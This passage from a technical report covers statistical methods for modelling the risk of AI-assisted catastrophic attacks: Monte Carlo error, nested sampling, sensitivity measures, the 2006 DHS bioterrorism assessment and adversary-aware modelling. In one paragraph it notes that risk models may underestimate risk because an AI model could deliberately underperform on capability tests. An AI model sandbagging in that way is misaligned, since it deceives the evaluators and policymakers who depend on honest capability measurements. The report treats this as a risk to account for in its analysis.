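The interval is most useful when people need to know how much the estimate could change with better evidence. Analysts can also report the chance that the rate exceeds a chosen limit. In the example, the chance that the rate is above 1 in 100 per year rises from 8% at baseline to 28% with shared uplift. A policymaker might find this probability easier to use than a 7.5-fold rise in a mean, though it doesn't show how far above the limit the rate could be.

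"AI multiplies the risk by 3.4" and "AI multiplies the risk by 7.5" are both correct summaries of the same simulation, so an analyst who has room for only one number in a headline has to at least say which statistic it is.

### What more runs can and cannot fix

Two people who run the same model with different random numbers will get slightly different means. This sampling error comes from the computation and shrinks as the number of runs grows. The standard error of the mean is

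$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the results and $n$ the number of runs. In the shared case, $\sigma$ is about 11.5 times the mean, so 10,000 runs leave a standard error of about 11.5% of the mean. A million runs reduce it to just over 1%. The median settles much faster and has a standard error of about 3% after 10,000 runs.

Running the simulation more times does not narrow the 90% interval, which stays at roughly 0.00007 to 0.10 because its width comes from the ranges the experts gave. If an analyst reported the mean after a million runs as "0.031, plus or minus 1%", the 1% would describe the precision of the calculation, but a reader could easily think the risk itself was known that precisely.

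The NRC advises analysts to repeat the calculation with more and more runs until the standard error levels off or falls below a preset limit. It also recommends Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each input's distribution into slices of equal probability and draws from every slice, so that fewer runs cover the whole range. With a tail this long, a short simulation may still miss the highest rates. Its mean and its estimate of $\sigma$ will then be too low, and the standard error will be misleadingly small.

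### Nested sampling

The 90% interval in the example covers epistemic uncertainty about the rate. It isn't a forecast of the number of attacks next year, which will probably be zero even if the rate is near the top of the interval. To show both epistemic uncertainty and chance variation, an analyst can use nested sampling, also called two-dimensional or second-order Monte Carlo. An outer loop draws the uncertain parameters, and an inner loop holds them fixed while it simulates chance outcomes. *Assurance for clinical trial design with normally distributed outcomes* (2017) describes the procedure for risk analyses based on expert opinion.

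For the attack chain, the outer loop draws values for the number of attempts, the stage probabilities and the uplift, which together determine one possible attack rate. The inner loop simulates many years at that rate, some with an attack and most without. The outer loop then draws another set of inputs. This produces a separate distribution of yearly outcomes for each possible state of the world.

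Suppose a government wants to know the chance of at least one successful attack in ten years, and the rate is unknown but constant. In the shared case, the simulation gives about 12% if it draws the inputs once and keeps them for the whole decade, and about 20% if it draws new inputs every year. Drawing new inputs every year treats uncertainty about a constant rate as if the rate itself changed from year to year. When the inputs are drawn once, a high rate persists for the whole decade, so successful attacks cluster in the same simulated decades and more decades have none.

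The analyst partly decides what counts as chance. *Hybrid Uncertainty Sensitivity Analysis Based on the HSIC for High-Dimensional Responses* (2026) says that the distinction between chance and doubt depends on how the analyst builds the model, not on intrinsic properties of the physical world. Differences in skill between attackers belong in the inner loop if each simulated attempt comes from a different attacker. Doubt about attackers' average skill belongs in the outer loop.

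Murray and colleagues use only one loop to keep the model simple, and they mention the two-loop version as a possible extension. Each run draws one value for every input and then calculates the result without simulating chance, so all the spread is epistemic and the output is a distribution of *expected* annual harm. Murray, Quarks and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount. Calculating that probability for the harm in an actual year requires modeling how losses vary from attack to attack, as well as the uncertainty about their average.

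Nesting can take a lot of computation. Ten thousand outer draws with ten thousand simulated years each come to 100 million years. Cutting the inner loop to 100 years would save time, but at the median rate of 0.0027 a year, about three-quarters of the inner loops would contain no attack, and the analyst would estimate a rate of zero for each of them. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (2017) finds that for most calculations, more outer draws alone don't remove this kind of error, and the inner loop has to grow too. Under its general bound, halving the typical error can take sixteen times as many samples in total, compared with four times for an ordinary simulation.

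For simple questions, an analyst can skip the inner loop. For example, at an annual success rate of $r$, the chance of at least one success in ten years is exactly $1 - e^{-10r}$, so one loop over the uncertain inputs is enough.

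## What sensitivity analysis shows and what it leaves out

With a shared uplift draw, the three-stage example gave a 90% interval from 0.00007 to 0.10 successful attacks a year. The simulation doesn't show which guesses make that interval so wide, or which would be worth improving. To find out, analysts use sensitivity analysis, which examines how a model's output changes as its inputs or assumptions change. Different methods suit different questions, and Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues warn in *The Future of Sensitivity Analysis* that these methods can give conflicting results for the same problem. They advise analysts to decide which question they want to answer before choosing a method, since many just use whatever is customary in their field.

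### Changing one input at a time

The simplest method moves one input to the low and high ends of its range while all the others stay at their central values. In the three-stage example, it gives these rates:

| Input | Range | Attacks per year at the low end | Attacks per year at the high end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts per year | 10 to 1,000 | 0.00027 | 0.027 |
| Shared uplift coefficient | 0.75 to 3 | 0.00034 | 0.022 |
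| Any one stage probability | 0.0067 to 0.06 | 0.0009 | 0.0081 |

A tornado chart draws these results as horizontal bars, with the longest at the top. Here the longest bar ends at 0.027. About 15% of the simulation's runs produce a higher value, and they contribute 88% of the mean. Most of these runs combine several high inputs, which cannot happen when only one input is varied.

Raising attempts from 100 to 1,000 adds 0.024 to the rate, and raising the uplift coefficient from 1.5 to 3 adds 0.019. Doing both adds 0.213, about five times the sum of the separate effects. The difference between the combined effect and that sum is called an interaction.

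Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, show that changing one input at a time covers little of the possible variation. With three inputs, the possible combinations form a cube. Moving one input at a time from the centre reaches the middle of each face but never a corner, so every tested point lies within a sphere that just touches the faces and fills about half the cube. With ten inputs, as in the ransomware model, the equivalent sphere fills 0.25% of the space, and the tested points don't fill even that. About a third of the 280 highly cited papers that Saltelli and colleagues reviewed used this method, although few of the models were demonstrably linear. The method is appealing because any change in the result must come from the one input that moved.

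In a model that only multiplies its inputs, this flaw distorts the size of the effects more than their order. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each input's effect on the log of the result doesn't depend on the others. A tornado chart of a simple chain can therefore rank the inputs correctly but still leave out most of the risk.

The ranking can also fail when attackers have alternative methods. Suppose they can try both method A and method B at one stage, and the central guess is that B works 95% of the time. If an analyst always keeps B at that value, raising A's chance of success from 10% to 90% raises the stage probability only from 95.5% to 99.5%, so A looks unimportant. But if defenders have blocked B so that it works 5% of the time, the same change in A raises the stage probability from 14.5% to 90.5%.

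### Rank correlation

Rank correlation uses runs the simulation has already produced. The analyst ranks the runs by one input, ranks them again by attack rate, and measures how closely the two orders agree, on a scale from −1 to 1. This shows whether high values of the input tend to accompany high attack rates while the other inputs also vary. With a shared uplift draw, the correlations are 0.61 for attempts, 0.55 for uplift and 0.29 for each stage.

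Rank correlation uses only the order of the values, so a few enormous rates can't dominate the result. But it can miss an effect that changes direction. Suppose a larger group of attackers has more skills but is also more likely to include an informer, so medium-sized groups succeed most often. The correlation between group size and success could then be close to zero even though size matters a great deal.

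### Shares of the variance

Sobol' indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol', divide the variance of the output among the inputs. For an output $Y$ and an input $X_i$, the first-order index is

$$S_i = \frac{\text{Var}(\text{E}[Y \mid X_i])}{\text{Var}(Y)}$$

To calculate the index, the analyst holds $X_i$ at one value, averages the output over all the other inputs, and repeats this for many values of $X_i$. The index is the variance of those averages divided by the total variance of the output. An index of 0.4 means that learning the true value of $X_i$ would remove 40% of the output's variance on average.

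The total index reverses the procedure. It holds every other input fixed and measures how much variance remains on average:

$$T_i = \frac{\text{E}[\text{Var}(Y \mid X_{-i})]}{\text{Var}(Y)}$$

Here $X_{-i}$ means all the inputs except $X_i$. If the inputs are independent, the total index includes every interaction that involves $X_i$, and the first-order index includes none.

On the logarithm of the attack rate, the three-stage example has no interactions (apart from the rare runs that reach the cap), so the two indices are equal. The squared logarithms that gave the width of the interval also give the shares. Attempts contribute 1, the three stages 0.68 and a shared uplift draw 0.82. Dividing each by the total of 2.50 gives the second row of this table:

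| Assumption about the draws | Attempts | Three stages | Uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate uplift draws, independent stages | 51% | 35% | 14% |
| Shared uplift draw, independent stages | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Shared uplift draw, one source of error for all stages | 26% | 53% | 21% |

The uplift coefficient has the same range in the first two rows, but its share more than doubles because of an assumption about correlation. The ranking does not test that assumption. In the third row, a single error shifts all three stage probabilities together, and the stages move from last place to first. Razavi and colleagues say that nearly all applications of sensitivity analysis assume uncorrelated inputs, and that ignoring correlation can bias the results or even make them false.

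An input that accounts for a large share of the variance can also seem more decisive than it is. Knowing the exact number of attempts would reduce the variance in the second row by 40%, but the 90% interval would still extend a factor of 17 on either side of the median, down from 38.

Applied to the rate itself, the same method gives very different numbers. With a shared uplift draw, and ignoring the cap, the indices are roughly:

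| | Attempts | Three stages as a group | Uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-order index | 5% | 2% | 3% |
| Total index | 87% | 74% | 80% |

The first-order indices add up to only 10% because interactions account for the other 90% of the variance. An analyst who reported only the first row might conclude that none of the inputs matters much. The total indices add up to far more than 100% because each interaction counts once for every input involved.

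### Shapley attribution

Shapley attribution gives each input one share, and the shares add up to 100%. It comes from game theory, where it divides a joint gain fairly among the players who produced it. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, define an input's share as

$$Sh_i = \sum_{u \not\ni i} \frac{|u|!\,(d-|u|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[c(u \cup \{i\}) - c(u)\big]$$

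where $d$ is the number of inputs, $u$ is any set of inputs that leaves out $i$, and $c(u)$ is the share of the variance that knowing those inputs would explain. In other words, the analyst imagines learning the inputs in every possible order and averages how much each one adds when its turn comes. For the attack rate in the example, attempts get 37%, the stages as a group 30% and uplift 33%.

The shares still add up when inputs are correlated, which makes them easier to interpret than Sobol' indices in that case. But they don't show what causes the spread. Iooss and Prieur report that two inputs always get the same share if each exactly determines the other. An input that doesn't appear in the model's formula could therefore get a large share simply because it is correlated with one that does.

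An analyst can also use Shapley values to explain the rise in risk due to AI, instead of the spread of the estimates. In this report's first example, AI multiplied attempts by 1.5 and the chance of success by 2, which raised the yearly probability from 0.0005 to 0.0015. If attempts change first, they add 0.00025 and the chance of success adds 0.00075. If the chance of success changes first, each adds 0.0005. Averaging the two orders attributes 37.5% of the rise to attempts and 62.5% to the chance of success. Murray, Quarks and colleagues divide the rise this way for their cyber scenarios. If everyone agrees that AI helps a lot with one input, that input can explain most of the rise but hardly any of the uncertainty.

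### The value of information

None of these measures takes account of what anyone will do with the estimate. The expected value of information does, by measuring how much better a decision would turn out on average if the decision-maker learned an input first. For perfect knowledge of one input,

$$V_i = \text{E}\Big[\max_a \text{E}[U(a) \mid X_i]\Big] - \max_a \text{E}[U(a)]$$

where $a$ is the action and $U(a)$ its benefit minus its cost. Information that could not change the action has no value.

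*Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a choice between three protection systems that cost €13 million, €15 million and €17 million. The middle one has the lowest expected total of cost and damage, €15.84 million. The strengths of the three systems are equally uncertain, but learning the strength of the cheapest is worth €459,000, compared with €81,000 for the middle one and nothing for the most expensive. The cheapest might prove strong enough to choose instead of the middle one. The most expensive could not, because even if it prevented all damage, its €17 million cost would exceed the middle one's expected total.

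The same calculation applies to the attack chain. Suppose a successful attack would cost $10 billion and a government could buy a safeguard that halves the attack rate. At the mean rate of 0.031 a year, the safeguard would prevent $156 million of expected damage a year, so it is worth buying for $100 million. But if the government learned that the uplift coefficient was below about 1.7, the safeguard would not be worth that price.

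| What the government learns exactly | Yearly value if the safeguard costs $100 million | Yearly value if it costs $10 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts | $41 million | $0.4 million |
| Shared uplift coefficient | $36 million | $0.2 million |
| One stage probability | $12 million | almost nothing |

When the safeguard is cheap, hardly any finding would change the decision, even though the estimate is just as uncertain. Straub and colleagues note that value-of-information figures like these are upper limits on what research could be worth, since a real study leaves some uncertainty. They also show that a first-order Sobol' index matches the relative value of information if losses grow with the square of the error. Losses from a yes-or-no decision about a safeguard don't grow that way, so the input that contributes most to the variance may not be the best one to study.

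### What a ranking is good for

Sensitivity analysis is most reliable for finding inputs that don't matter within their stated ranges. If the experts agree that a stage's probability is between 0.8 and 0.95, that stage, added to the example, would account for less than 0.1% of the variance of the logarithm. An analyst could fix it at a middle value and use the experts' time on other inputs. That decision may need revisiting if conditions change. Razavi and colleagues give the example of a snowmelt setting in a model of river flow, which has no influence when there is no snow but dominates in the melt season. In an attack model, an easy stage could become the main obstacle after defenders improve their protection.

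A ranking can also direct research. Murray and colleagues suggest using it to find which input's uncertainty most raises the upper end of the risk estimate, and which disagreement between experts has the most influence. Suppose one expert expects 50 attempts a year and an uplift coefficient of 1.2 at each of three stages, while another expects 150 attempts and a coefficient of 2, and they agree on everything else. The gap in coefficients compounds to a factor of 4.6 over the three stages, which is more than the threefold gap in attempts, though it looks smaller in the raw answers. A facilitator with an hour for discussion should therefore spend most of it on uplift.

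### Narrow ranges look unimportant

All the variance shares depend on the ranges the experts supplied. If an overconfident expert puts the uplift coefficient between 1.2 and 1.9 instead of between 0.75 and 3, the median stays at about 1.5, but the share of the variance due to a shared uplift draw falls from 33% to 5%. A research funder who followed the ranking would then neglect uplift because the expert had been too sure about it.

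This happened when analysts assessed the proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. They relied on the rock being nearly impermeable, but later evidence could have raised the permeability figure by four orders of magnitude. A sensitivity ranking that tested only a narrow range around the original figure would not have revealed how much the results depended on it.

Saltelli and colleagues add that modellers may be tempted to narrow some input ranges when honest ones produce an output too wide to be useful. They recommend that analysts of policy models check whether anyone has inflated or deflated the uncertainties. This is hard to check for AI uplift because there is so little evidence on how wide an honest range would be.

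The ranking of inputs can depend on the shape of their distributions as well as the width. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (Hart and Gremaud, 2018) cites earlier work in which changing the inputs' distributions changed the order of the Sobol' indices. If an analyst can't justify choosing a lognormal over a log-uniform distribution, the resulting ranking isn't fully justified.

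### The ranking depends on the output

The following table shows what happens in the shared-draw case when the analyst fixes one input, or all three stages, at the median.

| Output | Nothing fixed | Attempts fixed | Stages fixed | Uplift fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median rate | 0.0027 | 0.0027 | 0.0027 | 0.0027 |
| Mean rate | 0.031 | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Chance that the rate exceeds 1 in 10 a year | 5.1% | 1.8% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
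| 90% interval for the uplift ratio | 0.42 to 27 | 0.42 to 27 | 0.42 to 27 | 3.4 only |

The width of the ranges doesn't affect the median output, because the medians multiply here. For the mean and the upper tail, uncertainty about attempts matters most. In the ratio of risk with AI to risk without it, attempts and stage probabilities cancel out, so all the uncertainty comes from the uplift coefficient.

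These results are consistent, but they could lead to different research plans. A developer deciding whether its model adds to the risk would study uplift. A government deciding how much to spend on protection would also want a better count of attackers. Readers can't tell which plan a report supports if it identifies "the most important input" without specifying the output.

### Omissions get no score

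An input fixed at a single value has no variance, so every variance-based measure gives it a score of zero. The same is true of anything the model leaves out. Some models include a "leak" term for the chance that an attack succeeds by a route nobody listed. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the term is important but set it to zero for simplicity, so the sensitivity analysis can't show how much the unlisted routes matter.

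Murray and colleagues' risk models also leave out the possibility that capability tests are inaccurate. Testers may fail to draw out everything an AI model can do, either because they make too little effort or because the model deliberately underperforms. That would make all the risk models underestimate the risk at once. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of this failure would have more influence than any other input if they included it, which a ranking of the existing inputs can't show.

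A wrong model structure causes the same problem. If attackers can skip a stage, or if defences improve after the first successful attack, sensitivity analysis of a fixed chain will still attribute 100% of the spread in its output to its inputs.

### Partial remedies

Analysts can vary the hyperparameters that they would otherwise fix. With a shared uplift coefficient of 1.2, 1.5 or 2, for example, the median rate is 0.0014, 0.0027 or 0.0064 respectively. They can also repeat the analysis with other distribution shapes and with shared or separate draws. Hart and Gremaud offer a check that needs no new model runs. It divides the possible input combinations into boxes, calculates which boxes would change a Sobol' index most if they had more or less weight, and recalculates the index with those weights. But the method cannot give weight to values outside the original ranges. If the true coefficient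 is 5 and no expert allowed for more than 3, reweighting won't reveal the error. None of these checks changes the list of stages.

Razavi and colleagues point out that choices about a model's structure can be inputs to a sensitivity analysis. The analyst could add a switch that randomly selects shared or separate uplift draws. But in the three-stage example, both settings give the same average logarithm of the rate, so the switch's first-order index would be zero even though it changes the mean rate from 0.018 to 0.031. Showing the results for both settings side by side is more informative than scoring the switch.

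Testing larger structural choices requires alternative models. One model might apply uplift to probabilities and another to odds, or one might use a single chain and another a separate chain for each type of attacker. Ideally different teams would build them, since, as Saltelli and colleagues note, teams given the same data can produce entirely different models. If the models' results differ by a factor of 20, an interval from any one of them is too narrow. Similar results are weaker evidence that the interval is wide enough, because the teams may have consulted the same few experts or all overlooked the same attack route.

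Publishing the model lets outsiders replace a number they doubt or add a missing stage and see how much the result changes. Most will still start from the published structure, and people with the best information about attackers, such as intelligence officers, may not be free to use it in public. For biological attacks, the reasoning behind a stage probability could itself help an attacker, so modellers may have to withhold it. Outsiders could then change the number but would be unable to judge whether it was reasonable.

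## Deep uncertainty and attackers who adapt

Sensitivity analysis tools such as tornado charts and variance shares start from distributions that someone has already chosen. Some critics argue that putting a probability distribution on a guess implies knowledge nobody has. They add that attackers look at the defences before deciding what to do, so their choices have no fixed probability for an expert to estimate. A simulation built on such inputs can therefore mislead its users, and its precise-looking output makes that more likely.

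The critics are describing deep uncertainty, in which analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities of its inputs. Analysts clearly face it with AI-assisted catastrophic attacks, but that may not be a reason to stop using probability distributions.

### What a distribution claims to know

An analyst who knows nothing about a probability might represent it with a uniform distribution from 0 to 1. If she does this independently for each of three stages of an attack, the product exceeds 0.5 only about 3% of the time, so she is about 97% sure that an attempt would be more likely to fail than to succeed. If she had put the uniform distribution on the attack as a whole, she would be only 50% sure. She has become confident about the whole attack by assuming she knows nothing about each stage. Other distributions have the same problem, because any distribution implies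 a definite probability for every range of values.

The usual reply is that a distribution describes the analyst's beliefs, not a fixed frequency in the world. That is fair when the beliefs have some basis. A microbiologist who says that novices would pass a laboratory stage between 5% and 50% of the time is drawing on some knowledge, even if the range is wide. But the simulation treats her range the same way as one that someone made up.

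A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, considered whether bioterrorism analysts needed an alternative to probability theory, such as fuzzy logic, to represent large uncertainties. It concluded that they did not, since probability theory was suited to the task. The committee also recommended that the government stop using its main probabilistic model of bioterrorism, mostly for other reasons.

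### The 2006 bioterrorism risk assessment

A presidential directive of April 2004 required the US Department of Homeland Security to assess biological threats every two years. The department hired the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research contractor, and completed its first assessment in January 2006.

*Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of the National Research Council's 2008 report, describes a 17-stage event tree that Battelle's analysts built, drawing on nuclear reactor studies. The tree began with how often a terrorist group would start an attack and ended with the authorities' response. The analysts ran it separately for each of 28 biological agents. One agent's tree had 1,184 scenarios and the largest had 192,928. A typical scenario had a probability of around one in ten billion and would kill tens of thousands of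 people or more.

Experts supplied a distribution for the probability of each branch. The computer drew 500 complete sets of probabilities and calculated expected deaths for each set. The main result was a ranking of the agents, with a mean and 5th and 95th percentiles for each.

The committee initially called the method adequate but incomplete. In its final report, it unanimously recommended that nobody base decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected the assessment's faults.

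The committee's main complaint was that the tree represented a terrorist's choice of target or agent as a random event, much as a reactor study represents a pump failure. If scientists discovered that one agent was far deadlier than they had thought, the estimated deaths would rise, but the probability that terrorists would choose it would stay the same. The committee thought that for a problem this complex, the probability of an attacker's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input".

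Five of its members, Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), use the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an example in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*. They argue that experts using this method would have given small probabilities to the choice of target and to the use of planes, and that multiplying these by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant. But a correct event tree adds up the risks from every combination of target and method, which weakens the example. If an attacker has 1,000 possible combinations, each can be unlikely while their total risk is large. The example still shows why nobody should dismiss scenarios one at a time because each is improbable.

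The National Research Council committee also objected to how the department presented its results. The department had divided each agent's figure by the total for all agents, so that the means added up to 1, and had not published the total. If better detection and response cut the expected deaths from every agent to a third, the committee pointed out, no published figure would change. In its rebuttal of a draft, DHS (2008) replied that it had explained the procedure and that White House staff had wanted relative risks. Even if both claims are true, they don't answer the criticism, because a ranking can help someone decide which vaccine to develop first but not whether any of the vaccines is worth its cost.

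The assessment also contained an arithmetical mistake in the expected number of successful attacks. If terrorists succeed once and each further attack succeeds with probability $\lambda$ until one fails, that number is $1/(1-\lambda)$, or 10 when $\lambda$ is 0.9. The assessment's formula gave 1.25, and a later correction gave 91. DHS admitted the error but said that it cancelled out of the normalised results. The committee's more basic objection to this part of the model was that a first attack would change all the other probabilities too.

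### One number or a distribution

The committee also wanted experts to give a single probability for each branch instead of a distribution. This recommendation would apply equally to most Monte Carlo models of AI misuse. Suppose outcome $i$ has an uncertain probability $\xi_i$ and leads to harm with distribution $f_i(x)$. The overall distribution of harm is then

$$f(x) = \sum_i \text{E}(\xi_i)\, f_i(x)$$

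which depends only on the mean of each $\xi_i$. The rest of each expert's distribution makes no difference to expected deaths, or to the chance of any particular death toll.

DHS answered that without distributions, officials would have taken the ranking of agents as firm. This is a good reason to keep the distributions, because the committee's proof covers only the harm that might occur and doesn't address how firm the estimate is.

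Single numbers can also give the wrong mean when one error affects several stages. In the three-stage example, using the mean uplift coefficient of 1.64 at every stage raises the mean rate 4.4-fold, while a shared draw raises it 7.5-fold. Experts could reach 7.5 with single numbers only by giving a higher uplift at each later stage, because success at the earlier ones is evidence that AI helps a lot, and few would think to do this.

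### Estimating the choices of someone who is watching

The department rejected the charge that it had treated terrorists like earthquakes. It said the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had already considered what terrorists want and how they decide. The department also asked two risk analysts, Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, to poll leading experts, and reported that the use of probabilistic risk assessment for terrorism was at least open to debate. Some of those experts thought any analysis of terrorism that left it out would have a serious shortcoming. The department had an obvious interest in this result, but the poll does suggest that not everyone in the field had rejected the method.

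Ezell and colleagues published a fuller defence in 2010, saying that intelligence agencies are arguably among the best sources on how adversaries think, even though their information is incomplete. The practical problem is to turn what the agencies know into inputs and use those alongside other models of terrorist behaviour.

Gerald Brown, who had served on the committee, disagreed. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) call such uses of the method "unjustified in general", because terrorists can research their options before they act. In a reply to Ezell, Brown and Cox add that asking analysts to allow for what terrorists know may be "worse than useless" when terrorists know things the analysts don't.

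Suppose an attack succeeds 10% of the time on a guarded building and 90% of the time on an unguarded one. Analysts know that one of two buildings is unguarded, but not which. If they assume each is equally likely to be the target, they calculate a 50% chance of success. But an attacker who has watched both buildings will choose the unguarded one and succeed 90% of the time.

Analysts who realise that the attacker can watch the buildings will also arrive at 90%, as Ezell's side would expect, but they still can't tell which building needs a guard. If they don't know what the attacker has learned, they can't calculate the 90% either. "Unjustified in general" therefore seems right if it means that nothing guarantees a sound answer, but some estimates of an attacker's choice may still be useful.

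The estimates are most likely to mislead when someone uses them to compare defences. An analyst's judgement of what a group would do today may be quite good, but it depends on today's defences, which the comparison is meant to help change.

### Letting the attacker choose

In a game or decision model, the analyst estimates what each option offers the attacker and assumes the attacker picks the best one. Suppose attackers have two methods. Method A succeeds 10% of the time and method B 5%, and both do the same harm. Experts expect 70% of attackers to use A. Spending the government's whole budget on A would cut A's success rate to 1%, and spending it all on B would cut B's to 0.5%. If the government splits the budget, each rate falls in proportion to the share spent on that method.

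| Budget | A succeeds | B succeeds | Average if 70% always use A | Result if attackers pick the better method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing spent | 10% | 5% | 8.5% | 10% |
| All on A | 1% | 5% | 2.2% | 5% |
| 70% on A, 30% on B | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.7% |

If the model assumes that 70% of attackers use method A whatever the defences, the best plan is to spend the whole budget defending against A, which seems to cut the success rate by about three-quarters. But if attackers can see the new defences, they switch to B and the rate falls by only half. Splitting the budget then works better because it leaves no easy method to switch to. Assuming a fixed attack probability therefore leads to the wrong decision, even if the 70% figure was accurate before the government spent anything.

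*Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, another chapter of the National Research Council's 2008 report, proposes three ways to model attackers who adapt. One keeps the event tree but replaces each random terrorist choice with a decision that maximises expected damage. *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2009) develops this approach. Parnell chaired the committee that wrote the 2008 report.

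A second proposal has three steps. The defender chooses investments $d$, the attacker sees them and chooses an attack $a$, and the defender responds with whatever measures $m$ the investments allow:

$$\min_d \; \max_a \; \min_m \; \big(\text{damage}_{d,a} - \text{reduction}_{d,a,m}\big)$$

The remaining proposal allows for uncertainty about the damage figures. The analyst draws many random versions of the table of outcomes, solves the game for each, and counts how often each option is best. If one method is best for the attacker in 60% of the draws and another in 40%, the analyst uses those shares as the probabilities of attack, so nobody has to guess them directly. The analyst is also less likely to ignore a threat that is only slightly less attractive to the attacker than the worst one.

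All three also require the analyst to guess what attackers want, how much they can find out, which options they have and what those options cost. The committee assumed that terrorists try to maximise the damage the defender wants to minimise, and noted that if they have other aims, the defender will do better than the model predicts. This assumption provides a useful safety margin, but the margin covers only the attacks in the model and relies on the damage estimates.

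DHS thought the assumption unrealistic. Even after a decade of modelling, its own researchers couldn't always predict the consequences of a biological attack, so terrorists were unlikely to know which early choices would do the most harm. A proper model would need data on the consequences that terrorists *expect*, which nobody has. In the two-method example, if attackers identify the better method only 80% of the time (another guess), spending everything on A gives a success rate of 4.2%, between the 2.2% and 5% in the table.

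Replacing the choice probabilities also doesn't produce a yearly risk. The committee called the stage for how often terrorists start an attack a distracting embellishment and wanted to remove it. So its models can compare defences given that someone attacks, but they don't supply $N$, the number of attempts per year. Somebody still has to estimate $N$ before comparing the risk with a limit such as one attack in 100 years.

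Published models of AI misuse mostly assume that attackers and defenders don't change their behaviour. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed this and other weaknesses. Modellers could include how each side reacts to the other over time, or simulate many individual attackers and defenders, but each addition would require them to estimate more numbers. They could instead keep the models simple and replace them often. Some participants doubted that the field had the resources to keep up.

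### Bounds instead of one distribution

An analyst who can't justify a single distribution can report what follows from weaker assumptions. The simplest method treats each input as a range and calculates the lowest and highest possible results. If the 90% intervals in the three-stage example were hard limits, the attack rate with AI would be between about 0.000001 and 5.8 a year. The simulation's 90% interval was far narrower, 0.00007 to 0.10, largely because it assumed that most inputs were independent, so they were rarely all extreme at once.

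A range of this kind is hard to use, but it shows how much the simulation's narrower answer depends on assumptions about distribution shape and independence, which the experts may not have addressed.

Analysts can also put bounds on probabilities. Suppose each of three stages has a 0.02 chance of success averaged over all attackers, and nobody knows how success at one stage relates to success at another. The chance of passing all three could be anywhere from zero, if the attackers who pass one stage always fail another, to 0.02, if the same attackers pass every stage. If the stages were independent, the chance would be 0.000008, which is 2,500 times lower than the upper bound.

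A probability box, or p-box, applies the same idea to a whole distribution. The analyst draws two curves, which give the lowest and highest chance that the rate is below each possible value, and claims only that the true curve lies between them.

Another option is to keep a set of distributions and run the simulation with each. In the three-stage example, suppose some experts put the median number of attempts at 30 and others at 300, and their medians for the uplift coefficient range from 1.2 to 2. With the same spreads as before, the chance that the rate exceeds 0.01 a year is 7.5% with the lowest medians and 62% with the highest, compared with 28% in the original simulation. Reporting this range preserves the disagreement, though the analyst still has to decide which experts' medians to include.

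The workshop participants favoured a broader version of this, in which analysts compare several models with different structures. Jackson and colleagues note that two models can give different estimates of yearly damage and still rank safeguards in the same order, which may be enough to choose between the safeguards. They also suggest combining models as weather forecasters do, by giving more weight to those that have predicted well. But models of catastrophic attacks have no record of past predictions to check, so any weights would be guesses too.

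### Finding the inputs that reverse a decision

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making for problems where people can't agree on probabilities. The analyst starts with a proposed decision and runs the model over a wide range of inputs to find the combinations where the decision turns out badly. The decision makers then consider whether those combinations are plausible and look for an option that does reasonably well across them.

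Suppose a successful attack would cost $10 billion, and a government is thinking of refusing a safeguard that would halve the attack rate for $50 million a year. The safeguard is worth its price if the rate is above 0.01 a year. With the three stages at their medians of 0.02, $N$ attempts a year and an uplift coefficient of $u$ at every stage, the rate is $N \times (0.02u)^3$. It reaches 0.01 when

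$$u = \frac{(0.01/N)^{1/3}}{0.02}$$

| Attempts per year | Uplift per stage needed to reach 0.01 | Total uplift over three stages | Chance of exceeding it, on the experts' curve for uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5.0 | 125 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 2.3 | 12.5 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 1.08 | 1.25 | 78% |

Readers can use the first three columns without accepting any distribution. With about 10 attempts a year, the safeguard is worth adopting only if AI makes each stage at least five times as likely to succeed. With 1,000 attempts, it is worth adopting if AI makes each stage just 8% more likely to succeed, and above 1,250 it is worth adopting even without AI. A simulation that draws attempts and uplift from their distributions gives a single 24% chance that the rate exceeds the limit, which doesn't show how much the answer depends on the number of attempts.

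The table also shows that people may be able to decide on the safeguard without agreeing on uplift. Two experts who put uplift at 1.3 and 2 disagree by a factor of 3.6 over the three stages, but both should refuse the safeguard at 10 attempts a year and buy it at 1,000. Their disagreement affects the decision only between about 160 and 570 attempts a year. Police and intelligence agencies may know enough to say whether the true number is likely to fall in that range.

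Fixing the stage probabilities at 0.02 is a strong assumption. At 100 attempts, moving all three to the top of their ranges lowers the required uplift from 2.3 to 0.77, so the safeguard is worth buying even if AI slightly hinders attackers. Moving them to the bottom raises the required uplift to 7.0. A full analysis would search over the stage probabilities too.

If attackers switch methods in response to the safeguard, so that it cuts the attack rate by a fifth instead of a half, it is worth its price only when the rate without it exceeds 0.025 attacks a year. At 100 attempts, the required uplift rises from 2.3 to 3.1.

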